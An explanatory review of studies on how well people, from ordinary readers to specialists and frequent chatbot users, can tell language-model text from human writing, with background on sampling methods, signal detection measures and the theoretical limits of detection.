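# What Human Detection of Machine-Written Text Reveals About Language Models

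## Background: how models choose words and how detection is scored

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time by repeatedly estimating what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and their output now turns up in student essays, news articles, product reviews and private messages. Some people who read a lot of it say they can recognise it, often within a few sentences and before they can name a reason. Researchers test how often these readers are right and what they respond to. The results also tell us about the models, because people can reliably spot machine text only if it differs from human writing in some regular way, and a regular difference has a cause in the model's training or in how the software picks words.

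*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) compares detecting machine-written text with Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges messages with an unseen partner and tries to work out whether it is a machine. Turing's interrogator can ask more questions when she is unsure, while someone judging a finished essay has to decide from the text alone.

### Choosing the next word

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For example, if there were only three options after "The doctor listened to the patient's", a model might give 60% to "heart", 30% to "chest" and 10% to "story". Other software then draws one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities given the longer text. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a passage gives the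 probability of the passage. A language model is in this sense a probability distribution over every possible text, which is how *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) defines it.

Always choosing the most probable token works badly for open-ended writing. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared the output of several methods with human text for likelihood, diversity and repetition, and concluded that maximising probability is the wrong objective. Drawing tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities has a different problem. Most of the tens of thousands of tokens in a vocabulary are wrong at any given point, and the models' probability estimates for these unlikely tokens were unreliable.

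Developers therefore adjust the probabilities before the draw. Temperature, written T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probabilities in the doctor example change from 60, 30 and 10% to 78, 20 and 2%. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p or nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, "heart" and "chest" stay in and "story" is excluded.

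Human writers do sometimes pick "story", though. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people choose words that truncation would exclude. The study ran human-written fiction, Wikipedia articles and news reports through five open models from 2019 to 2024 and checked how each model ranked the words the writers had used. Usually the writer's word ranked first or second, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because writers occasionally chose words much further down the list. Truncation excluded about 18% of the human writers' tokens with k = 10, and about 8% with k = 50 or p = 0.9. In a separate analysis of GPT-2, the excluded tokens were mostly content words, the words that carry the meaning. The models were small and old by the standards of 2026, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots. But the mechanism applies to any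 system that cuts off the tail, so even a model with perfect probabilities would produce more predictable text than the people it learned from.

The size of the effect depends on the settings. Dubois and Yvon's group had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, write counterparts to 2,000 human texts and measured how many words a text runs before the share of distinct words drops below 72%. The average was 95 words for the human texts. For the model's texts, it was 28 at a temperature of 0.5, 70 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9, and 121 with no adjustment. The same model can be much more repetitive than people or somewhat less so, so a detection result applies to a model at particular settings.

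People and software notice different things. *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (Ippolito and Callison-Burch, 2019) found that improvements in sampling had mainly made text more convincing to people, by introducing statistical oddities that automatic detectors catch easily.

### From base model to assistant

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of existing text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, as an exam paper would. A perfect base model with no sampling adjustments would produce text with the same statistics as its training data.

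Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual sequence. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference tuning, it learns from human or AI judgments, for instance by shifting probability towards the better of two candidate answers. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model writes many attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable.

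Pretraining rewards a model for matching what people wrote, while preference tuning rewards it for producing what people or graders like to receive. If raters slightly prefer answers with a tidy structure and a friendly opening, training can make the model write that way almost every time. Laubrock describes an influential view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, that post-training adds little knowledge and mostly teaches format and style. If so, post-training is an obvious possible source of the habits that readers notice. Laubrock's own tests on six open-weight models partly fit the hypothesis. Post-training mostly changed how a model turned its internal representation of a text into an answer, and changed the representation itself much less, but the changes were not confined to the last steps of processing.

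### Distributional quirks

A distributional quirk is a feature that a model's texts show markedly more or less often, or with less variation, than comparable human texts. A fair comparison uses the same kind of text for both. Legal contracts are more repetitive than diaries, so comparing a model's contracts with human diaries will make the model look repetitive.

Some quirks are visible within a single text. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) asked people and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, to explain characters' behaviour in short stories. GPT-4's answers were longer and more redundant than the human ones and had fewer typing errors. The difference in length was much smaller with GPT-5, and punctuation and typing errors were more useful for telling its answers from human ones. A reader who saw only one GPT-4 answer could in principle notice that it was too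 long.

Other quirks only show up across many texts. If a model gives the heroine the same first name in a third of its stories, a reader will notice only after seeing several of them. Garcés Arias and colleagues mention reports that different models converge on similar outputs in open-ended tasks, and suggest that cutting off unlikely tokens is one reason. If models do converge, a person who switches chatbots may keep seeing the same patterns. Most differences in word frequency also show up only across texts. An ordinary word becomes a cue, a feature that a reader takes as evidence of who or what wrote the text, only for someone with a feel for how often people and models use it. Heavy users of language models may therefore have an advantage unrelated to general reading skill.

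Stylometry, the statistical measurement of writing style, is much older than language models. The Polish philosopher Wincenty Lutosławski set out its basics in 1890 and used it to put Plato's dialogues in chronological order. In the early 1960s Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace assigned twelve disputed *Federalist Papers* to James Madison by adding up small differences in how often Madison and Alexander Hamilton used ordinary words such as "upon". Stylometrists often discard nouns, verbs and adjectives because those follow the topic more than the author. Mosteller and Wallace had plenty of undisputed writing by both candidates, which someone judging a stranger's essay lacks. Garland (2026) points out in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that stylometrists have long known this version of the problem is hard.

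### How weak cues add up

No single word proves that a machine wrote a text, but weak evidence accumulates quickly. A likelihood ratio measures how much each cue contributes. It is the probability of seeing the cue if a machine wrote the text, divided by the probability of seeing it if a person did. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the cue multiplies the odds that a machine wrote the text by this ratio.

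Suppose, for illustration, that a word occurs 20 times per million words in human text and 400 times per million in a model's text. On average, it occurs 0.016 times in an 800-word article by a person and 0.32 times in one by the model. If occurrences are random, the chance of at least one is 1.6% in the human article and 27% in the model's, so the likelihood ratio is about 17. Suppose also that one article in ten comes from the model, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Finding the word at least once raises the odds to 17 to 9, a probability of 66%. Finding a second word with the same frequencies, independent of the first, multiplies the odds by 17 again and raises the probability to 97%.

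Nearly three quarters of the model's articles do not contain the word, and its absence lowers the probability that an article is machine-written only from 10% to about 8%. The ratio also depends on how often human authors use the word. In a field where they use it 200 times per million, the ratio falls below 2, and one appearance raises the probability only to 17%. Schnell stresses that there is no single distribution of human prose, since a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft write differently. A reader who learned the cue from one kind of writing can badly misjudge another.

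Whether the words are independent matters just as much. If the two words tend to appear together, perhaps as parts of a stock phrase, the first makes the second more likely in both human and machine writing. Suppose that, among articles containing the first word, the second appears in 60% of the model's and 20% of the human ones. It then multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 17, and the final probability is 85% instead of 97%. If the second word always accompanies the first, it adds no evidence. A reader who lists six signs of machine writing may have found one sign that produces the other five. A formal, cautious register, for example, brings long words, hedges and a lack of contractions.

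### Scoring a reader

Two rates measure how well a person can identify machine-written texts in a set with known authors. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts the person correctly calls machine-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts the person wrongly calls machine-written. Both rates will be high for a reader who tends to suspect that texts are machine-written. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates this tendency from the ability to tell the texts apart.

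The theory assumes that each text leaves the reader with an impression of some strength, on average stronger for machine text, and that the reader answers "machine" whenever the impression exceeds a personal threshold, the criterion. Where the criterion sits is the reader's response bias. How far apart the two sets of impressions lie is the reader's sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

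The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example with a true positive rate of 93.32% and a false positive rate of 30.85%. The z values are 1.5 and −0.5, so d′, their difference, is 2.0. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the texts apart.

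Accuracy, the share of correct answers, depends on both sensitivity and bias. The lenient reader in the table below comes from that example. The other two readers have the same d′, and the three differ only in how much evidence they need before answering "machine".

| Reader's criterion | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy, half the texts by machine | Accuracy, one text in ten by machine |
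|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 93% | 31% | 81% | 72% |
| Neutral | 84% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Strict | 31% | 0.6% | 65% | 93% |

The strict reader ranks last on one set of texts and first on the other, with no change in ability. On the set where one text in ten is machine-written, someone who calls every text human without reading it is right 90% of the time.

Many studies of detectors report a related measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation 100%; under the usual assumptions, a d′ of 2 corresponds to 92%. Laubrock's pilot study shows why AUROC is useful alongside the raw answers. Four commercial models judged short German chat messages, and each identified at most 16% of the AI-written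 ones. The confidence ratings of one model, Claude Opus 4.6, still ranked the messages in roughly the right order, with an AUROC between 69 and 90% depending on the prompt, so the model had some sensitivity but a very strong bias towards answering "human".

A d′ below zero means the judge was wrong more often than it would have been by guessing. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 had to say which of two answers came from a person, and scored −1.11. A bias towards one answer cannot produce such a score. GPT-4 had picked up a real difference in the length of the answers, but took the longer ones to be human.

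The measure d′ is independent of bias only if both sets of impressions follow normal curves of equal width, which researchers cannot check with a simple yes-or-no experiment. It also gives no usable value for a perfect score, because z(100%) is infinite. The common correction, described by Stanislaw and Todorov, treats a perfect score as if the person had got half a text wrong. A perfect score on 20 machine texts then counts as 97.5%, and one on 100 texts as 99.5%, so a higher d′ may reflect only a longer test.

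### How good any detector could be

Detection accuracy also has a limit that applies however skilled the judge is. Even a judge who knows exactly how probable every text is under the human source and under the machine source will make mistakes where the two overlap, because some texts could have come from either. The gap between the sources is measured by the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum, over all texts, of the absolute difference between the two probabilities. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. Schnell shows that if both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). Equivalently, Garland states that the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV.

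Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, brought this limit into the debate about AI text. They proved that

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

for every detector. At a distance of 0.1 the best possible AUROC is about 60%, and the best possible judge still gets 45% of texts wrong. To catch 90% of machine texts while flagging only 1% of human ones, a detector needs a distance of at least 0.89.

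They also argued, more pessimistically, that better models will imitate people more closely, which shrinks the distance and eventually makes detection hopeless. Their evidence came from simulated data and from GPT-2, where the estimated distance from human web text fell as the models got bigger. To make the estimate feasible, they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, which discards most of what a reader would notice. The larger problem is that GPT-2 was a base model, and base models are trained to match human text. Preference tuning rewards something else, so an assistant can get better at its job for years without writing any more like people do.

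Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that detection is possible even when the distance is small, given enough text. If each sentence adds a little independent evidence, the distance between collections of sentences approaches 1 as the collections grow. The number of sentences needed grows as 1/δ², where δ is the distance for a single sentence, so halving δ quadruples that number. In their tests on news and Wikipedia passages, the AUROC of ready-made detectors rose from around 50% to around 90% as the text got longer.

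They also report that a simple classifier went from 73% to 97% when it saw two texts from the same source instead of one. That gain looks too large. Under the assumptions behind d′, using two equally informative and independent texts should raise 73% to about 81%, so something else in the set-up may have helped, perhaps the way they built pairs from a limited pool of texts.

The two 2023 papers do not contradict each other, as Schnell notes, because one describes what happens as the sources become more alike and the other describes how more text helps detection while any difference remains. Detection is harder with real text than in the hopeful case for at least two reasons. First, sentences in one article share a topic and a tone, so each adds less evidence than an independent sentence would. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to account for this, which raises the number of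 sentences required. Second, machine text contains stretches that a human could just as well have written. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) adds such stretches to the theory and finds that they make detection harder. In the simplest version, if half of a machine text is human-like, the distance per sentence is halved and the judge needs four times as much text.

Garland adds a limit that does not depend on how good the models are. The calculations above assume one known human source, but a teacher reading an unfamiliar student's essay does not know how that student writes. If the teacher wants to protect every student from false alarms, the student whose natural style is closest to the machine's sets the limit. If that distance is 0.05 and the teacher accepts a false positive rate of 1% for each student, no method that looks only at the essay can catch more than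 6% of machine-written work. Earlier writing by the same student would change the problem, because the teacher would no longer have to consider everyone who might have written the essay.

Most readers perform far below these ceilings. Zhao and colleagues measured, on the same texts, how much information distinguished AI answers from human ones and how much of it people used. A classifier using a dozen measured features, such as length and punctuation, told GPT-4's answers from human ones with 98% accuracy and GPT-5's with 93%. People asked to pick the AI answer from a pair scored a d′ of 1.36 for GPT-4 and 0.77 for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 2.09 on the same task with its own answers.

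## Detection experiments with ordinary readers and subject specialists

Most detection experiments recruit members of the public without selecting them for experience with language models, so their samples consist largely of ordinary readers, who do not regularly use the models to write. In 2021 Elizabeth Clark and colleagues showed such readers stories, news articles and recipes and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. When the machine was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, untrained readers did no better than guessing. The researchers then tried three kinds of training: written guidelines, annotated examples, and comparisons of human and machine text. Accuracy rose only to 55%, according to the summary in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela, 2025). GPT-3 was a base model, though, so Clark's result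 is weak evidence about chatbots.

### Poems, news and short stories

Porter and Machery (2024) found that readers did slightly worse than chance at telling a chatbot's poems from those of well-known poets. They gave 1,634 people in the United States ten poems each. Five were by one poet, such as Chaucer, Emily Dickinson or Sylvia Plath, and ChatGPT-3.5 had written the other five "in the style of" that poet. The researchers used the first five poems the chatbot produced, without picking the best. Over 16,340 judgements, accuracy was 46.6%, and readers judged the chatbot's poems to be human-written more often than the poets' own.

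That accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about −0.17. Like GPT-4 in the study by Zhao and colleagues, the readers must have responded to some real difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Experience with poetry did not help, but few of the readers had much, since 90% read poems a few times a year or less. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) measured an accuracy of 50 to 52% on more everyday texts, such as dating and Airbnb profiles.

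In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) asked participants to rate news items on two sliders, one from "certainly machine" to "certainly human" and the other from "certainly fake" to "certainly legitimate". Participants could therefore rate an article as both machine-written and true. The machine items came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three small open models: Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The paper reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people. Average ratings on the machine-to-human slider differed by 0.04 standard deviations between human and machine items (p = .38). On a scale from 0 to 1, every model's average was between 0.44 and 0.55, and the small models passed for human about as often as GPT-4o. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items and fell after about 30, a decline the researchers attribute to fatigue.

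They conclude without qualification that people cannot tell machine-written text from human text, but the experiment included too little human text to establish that. About 98% of the items were machine-written. If participants saw items in that proportion, only about 46 of the judgements concerned human text, and the true difference between judgements of the two kinds of text could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.33 standard deviations. Accuracy is also hard to interpret, because when nearly every item comes from a machine, anyone who becomes more suspicious becomes more accurate. The early improvement may therefore reflect growing suspicion rather than learning. Suspicion may also explain why people who reported more familiarity with fake news were more accurate (r = .35). The evidence for fatigue is a decline in accuracy after 30 items, but this comes from a minority of participants, since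 three quarters judged 22 items or fewer.

The counts are also inconsistent. The paper gives a minimum of five items per person, so 1,054 people would have made more than 5,000 judgements.

Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University and colleagues used a better-balanced design in their short-story study, published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in 2026. In two of their experiments, described in the preprint *Bot or not*, 905 adults read both human-written and AI-generated stories and guessed the source of each, doing no better than chance. Participants who reported more expertise with AI tended to do better, but expertise with fiction made no such difference.

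The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported that only four in ten participants correctly identified the chatbot's stories. That score could be below or above chance, depending on how the researchers counted. If 40% is the share of chatbot stories that people recognised, guessing would give about 50%. If each participant had to classify one story of each kind correctly, guessing independently on each would succeed only 25% of the time, so 40% would be fairly good.

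### Teachers, reviewers and clinicians

People who know a subject may be able to spot machine text about it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 experiments published in 2025 and early 2026 on text, images and voices, many of them with specialists. The table gives some of the results for text.

| Readers | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 63 university lecturers | Excerpts resembling German theses | 57% of AI texts and 64% of human texts correct |
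| 60 trainee teachers | Essays in the style of 17-year-olds | 49.9% correct |
| 20 university English instructors | Translations from English into Arabic | 28% of machine translations recognised |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% correct |
| 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Manuscripts of about 2,500 words | 54% correct |
| 45 psychologists and psychotherapists | Answers to newspaper readers' mental health questions | No better than chance (p = .27) |
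| 5 medical professionals | Reports on spinal MRI scans | 78% correct |
| 2 raters for a physical therapy programme | Personal statements | 97% and 99% accurate |

Across the studies of personal statements, manuscripts and essays, average accuracy, weighted by sample size, was 58%. Ramos's table does not list which models wrote the texts, so it cannot show whether text from newer models is harder to spot.

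Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were statistically above 50%, but that count understates how well readers did. Ramos calculated each confidence interval from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each one judged. The two physical therapy raters were 98% accurate, but their interval runs from 33 to 100%, so their result does not count as better than chance. The result for the 63 lecturers does not count either, because their interval, roughly 48 to 72%, also includes 50%.

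Hack, Resnik and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence without consensus?*, tested more recent models. They took 15 published urology studies and had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each write a new abstract from the text of each paper. Eight urologists, seven of them residents, read all 60 abstracts without knowing which were AI-written. They recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. Hack and colleagues also list earlier experiments with medical reviewers, with widely varying results. In one from 2023, reviewers identified 68% of ChatGPT's abstracts. In an essay contest run by the journal *Stroke*, experienced reviewers were right 50% of the time.

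The design of the urology study may explain why expertise helps so little. A urologist may notice an implausible result or a treatment nobody uses, but all four abstracts reported the same study, and the researchers had told the models to use only findings from the paper. That left differences in wording, emphasis and organisation, which a medical career does not obviously train anyone to judge.

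Specialists do better when the human texts are less polished. *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions* (Bulla, Scocco and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to 20 questions that viewers had posted on a Brazilian video channel about eye disease. Four chatbots from early 2024 and four doctors answered each question. Two other retina specialists judged who had written the answers and were right in most cases. Some of the doctors' answers were very informal, including one that recommended a consultation, asked the viewer to share the channel's videos and signed off with "Hug!". Readers without specialist training could probably recognise that answer as human too.

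### Discrimination, leaning and preference

The urologists labelled 49.3% of the AI abstracts as AI, but only 37.6% of the human ones. Someone who was guessing would say "AI" equally often for both, so the urologists were probably not just guessing, even though 49.3% is close to half. The published rates are enough to calculate d′ for each model and for the lecturers in Ramos's review.

| Readers and source of the AI texts | AI texts called AI | Human texts called AI | d′ |
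|---|---|---|---|
| Urologists, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 38% | 0.06 |
| Urologists, Gemini 3 Flash | 51% | 38% | 0.34 |
| Urologists, GPT-5.5 | 57% | 38% | 0.49 |
| Lecturers, thesis-like excerpts | 57% | 36% | 0.53 |

The urologists could hardly tell Claude's abstracts from human ones, and had a weak ability to pick out GPT-5.5's. Even a d′ of 0.49 gives an unbiased reader only about 60% accuracy on an even mix of texts. GPT-5.5's abstracts may have been easier to spot because they contained 66 numbers on average, compared with 30 in the human ones. These estimates are rough, since they come from eight readers and 15 human abstracts.

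Hack and colleagues mostly compare the percentage of human abstracts that readers identified correctly with the same percentage for each model's abstracts. This comparison measures the readers' tendency to answer "human" more than their skill. On this basis, the paper describes GPT-5.5's abstracts as no different from human ones in detectability, although the urologists called them AI 1.5 times as often as they did the human abstracts.

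This leaning varies between experiments. Hack and colleagues cite a similar study of ear, nose and throat abstracts in which 20 clinicians leaned the other way, mistaking human abstracts for AI more often than the reverse. The English instructors who recognised only 28% of machine translations may have misread a real difference, as the poetry readers did, or they may have answered "human" most of the time. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often they called human translations machine-made.

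Familiarity with a subject can also bias readers toward one answer without making them better at telling texts apart. Schlippe and colleagues asked 89 people whether news about South Africa was true or fake, which is a different question from who wrote it. The fake articles were real ones that GPT-4o had altered. South Africans rated the true articles more accurately than other participants did, but the fake ones less accurately, because they trusted all the articles more. Overall, the two groups' errors were almost the same size.

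To measure how much people liked the poems, Porter and Machery had another 696 people rate ten of them on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT's poems scored about one point higher for overall quality than the famous poets' work. But people rated poems 0.8 points lower when told that AI had written them than when told that a poet had. Porter and Machery think readers did worse than chance at telling the poems apart because they found the chatbot's poems easier to follow, expected to prefer human poetry, and so took their own enjoyment as a sign of a human author. In the first experiment, readers explained their answers by saying that a poem "doesn't make sense" five times as often for the human poems as for the chatbot's. When the researchers controlled for how much people liked each poem, the chatbot's advantage in seeming human disappeared.

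Weisberg and colleagues found the same two effects in fiction. Participants rated the ChatGPT stories as better and more absorbing, but gave any story higher ratings if they believed a person had written it. According to MITSMR Middle East, the experiment used three human stories and three by ChatGPT, so readers may have preferred those three stories rather than ChatGPT's fiction in general. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, by Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, raters could not tell human from AI text in a blind test, but strongly favoured whichever text was labelled "Human Generated".

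Neither a preference for AI text nor a preference for text labelled as human therefore shows whether people can detect AI text. The urologists recognised GPT-5.5's abstracts most often and also gave them the lowest quality ratings. They recognised Claude's least often and rated them about the same as the human ones.

### What an average near 50% can hide

A group could average 54%, as the surgeons did on full manuscripts, because everyone is slightly better than chance or because a few readers are highly skilled and the rest guess. For example, if one reader in ten is right 90% of the time and the other nine guess, the average is 54%.

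A short test cannot distinguish the few skilled readers from the lucky ones. Someone who guesses at random on ten poems has a 5.5% chance of getting at least eight right, so about 90 of Porter and Machery's 1,634 participants could have done so by luck. To identify skilled readers, researchers need to give each person many texts or retest the high scorers on new ones.

Averaging can hide readers' leanings in the same way. Loth and colleagues sorted their participants into "Skeptics", who gave low ratings whatever the source, and "Believers", who gave high ones. The average of the two groups falls in the middle of the scale even if hardly anyone is unsure. The poetry readers show no sign of such a split. The share of poems they called human had a variance of 0.021 between readers, slightly below the 0.025 expected if each reader had flipped a coin ten times.

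Results also depend on how the texts are chosen. Köbis and Mossink (2021) compared poems by GPT-2 with human ones. Readers could tell them apart when the researchers drew the machine poems at random, but not when a person had picked the best. An experiment that uses selected output tests the selector's judgment as well as the model's writing. Porter and Machery avoided this problem, as did Hack and colleagues, who used the first abstract each model produced.

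Short texts may also explain low scores. More text gives a perfect judge more evidence, and the literature review in *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?* lists length among the factors that affect human accuracy. But more text does not help a reader who attends to the wrong features. The surgeons read about 2,500 words per manuscript and still reached only 54%.

The answer options raters are given can greatly affect their scores. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters classified texts from five conditions, ranging from purely human to purely AI, and were right 19% of the time. They could also answer that a text was a mixture, so their score can't be compared directly with a coin flip. They chose mixture for 29 of the 60 texts that were purely human or purely AI. They assigned the other 31 to a single source,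 and got only 8 of them right.

Detection also depends on whether people are looking for a machine. In one of the conversation experiments in Ramos's review, 21 women talked with a partner who might be a person or an AI. Their accuracy was 85% when the researchers had warned them the partner could be an AI and 52% when they had not. The sample is tiny, but the gap suggests people may miss machine text in daily life that they would catch in a test.

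Several experiments with ordinary readers come out clearly above chance:

- Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) measured 76% accuracy on answers to an online questionnaire.
- In Ramos's review, 576 Hungarian speakers correctly identified the author of narrative texts 66% of the time.
- In *A moral Turing test* (2026), people judged justifications for moral and non-moral choices, and accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%.

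Ordinary readers' average accuracy ranges from slightly below chance to about three quarters correct, depending on the model, the kind of text and the human writing used for comparison. Even for this group, then, the claim that people cannot tell machine-written text from human writing is too strong.

Readers' confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The urologists were right 61% of the time when they were extremely confident but 50% of the time one step lower on the five-point scale, and overall their confidence did not predict accuracy. The poetry readers were slightly more likely to be wrong when they felt sure. Self-reported expertise with AI was a better guide in Weisberg's experiments. If skill comes from exposure to model output, a sample of the general public will contain few skilled readers, and their scores will have little effect on the average.

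## Detection experiments with experienced readers

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) looked for skilled readers, whose ability a group average can hide. They hired freelancers to judge articles in batches of 60, then gave the best readers further batches written by other models.

Each batch paired 30 human-written articles from eight American publications, including the New York Times, National Geographic and Reader's Digest, with 30 written by a language model. The model received each original's title, subtitle and approximate length, and an instruction to quote relevant experts. Readers saw the 60 articles in random order and without titles, and did not know the articles came in pairs. For each one they answered "human" or "AI", rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced them and wrote a paragraph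 explaining their answer. A batch took six to eight hours. The researchers never told the readers which answers were right.

### Four experiments with the same five readers

GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024, wrote the AI articles for Experiment 1. Four ordinary readers recognised 56.7% of them, but also mistook 51.7% of the human articles for AI. Five experienced readers, who used language models daily or weekly, often for writing, recognised 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook 4.0% of the human ones for AI. These rates come from the summary table, but the paper's text gives slightly different false positive rates of 52.5% and 3.3%.

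The table's figures give a d′ of about 0.1 for the ordinary readers and 3.2 for the experienced ones. The urologists' d′ was never above 0.5. The ordinary readers did not realise they were close to guessing. Their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the experienced readers.

Only the experienced readers took part in the later experiments. The averages below come from their individual results. For Experiment 1, these results match the lower false positive rate.

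| AI articles by | Average true positive rate | Average false positive rate | Lowest individual true positive rate | Majority-vote errors in 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 87% | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 80% | 0 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 87% | 0 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 17% | 1 |

Experiment 2 tested whether the readers had learned only the habits of ChatGPT, which all five used. Four had never used Anthropic's Claude, yet three of them recognised at least 96.7% of its articles. The fourth recognised only 80% and also mistook nine of the 30 human articles for AI writing. This reader relied more than the others on a list of words that AI overuses, and did not know which words Claude favours. Russell and colleagues stress that the group's true positive rate hardly changed, but its false positive rate tripled, mostly because of this reader.

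In Experiment 3, GPT-4o rewrote its own articles sentence by sentence, a common way of evading automatic detectors. The researchers also gave the model the names of the people in the human articles, because readers had easily recognized machine-written articles by their invented names. The readers still distinguished human from machine-written articles as well as before.

While the study was under way, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Experiment 4 used its most capable version, o1-pro. Four of the five readers still recognised between 90 and 100% of the AI articles. The fifth recognised five out of 30 (16.7%), after recognising between 87 and 100% of the articles by earlier models. This reader had come to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used them often.

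A change in this reader's leaning toward one answer would not explain the drop. The reader flagged no human articles in either Experiment 3 or Experiment 4, and so showed no sign of judging human writing differently. Instead, the AI articles seemed more human. With the usual correction for perfect scores, the reader's d′ fell from about 3.6 to 1.2. An excellent score on one generation of models can therefore be followed by a poor score on the next, and the first score can't be used to predict the decline.

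### Why the group made only one mistake

The majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong about one article in 300, a total that includes a fifth experiment with o1-pro articles written to evade detection. This is much better than most of them did alone, but pooling can produce such a result without anyone being close to perfect. If five judges are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the probability that at least three are right is

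0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.991

The five readers averaged 91% individual accuracy over the 300 articles, and their majority vote was wrong on one. Independent mistakes would have led to about two or three wrong majority votes, so the result is compatible with independence. If the readers had all misjudged the same articles, the majority would have been wrong on nearly 30.

The readers' different habits help explain why their mistakes rarely coincided. Only one reader noticed the names of the people quoted. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another reader paid attention to whether quotations sounded like natural speech, and a third to how specific the details were and how well the article flowed. The single wrong verdict, on an o1-pro article, also fits this explanation, because the three readers who relied most on the same cues,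 vocabulary and sentence structure, did not find enough of the usual signs.

The majority vote never flagged any of the 150 human articles, but with a sample that small, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 2%. A single reader's verdict is much weaker evidence. If one article in ten is machine-written and a reader performs like the average experienced reader in Experiment 1, 28% of the articles that reader flags will be human-written.

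### How common such readers are

The paper's title attributes the skill to frequent use of ChatGPT for writing, and its main text reports that four recruits with backgrounds like the first top performer's did similarly well. The appendix describes a stricter selection. The researchers began with five people, one of whom edited AI text every day and scored almost perfectly. They then recruited ten more people, all frequent users who had professional experience in writing or editing and were used to editing model output.

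The ten started with a test of five difficult articles, each judged correctly by at most two of the original five readers. Five of them got at least four right and went on to the rest of the 60 articles. Four of those five reached the required score of 54 out of 60 and joined the original top performer.

Four out of ten people with the right background qualified. With such a small group, the true share could be from about 12 to 74%. Some of those who failed the short test may also be good readers, since a person who gets 70% of such difficult articles right would fail it almost half the time.

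The recruits had to score at least 90% on the articles in Experiment 1, so their results in that experiment partly reflect the selection. If luck had played a large part, their scores should have fallen on new articles. The group's average accuracy was 95% in Experiment 1, 92% with Claude and 95% with the paraphrased articles. Individual skill is therefore well established, at least for those models, but it is unclear how many experienced readers have it.

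It is also unclear which part of their experience matters. Three of the four ordinary readers worked with text too, as writers, tutors, copywriters or transcribers, so professional writing alone does not seem to be enough. The fourth worked in finance and operations and used language models daily, but not for writing. This suggests that people may learn to detect model prose by working closely on it, but four people are weak evidence. The causation could also run the other way if people with a good ear for style are more likely to become editors and to be offered AI text to edit.

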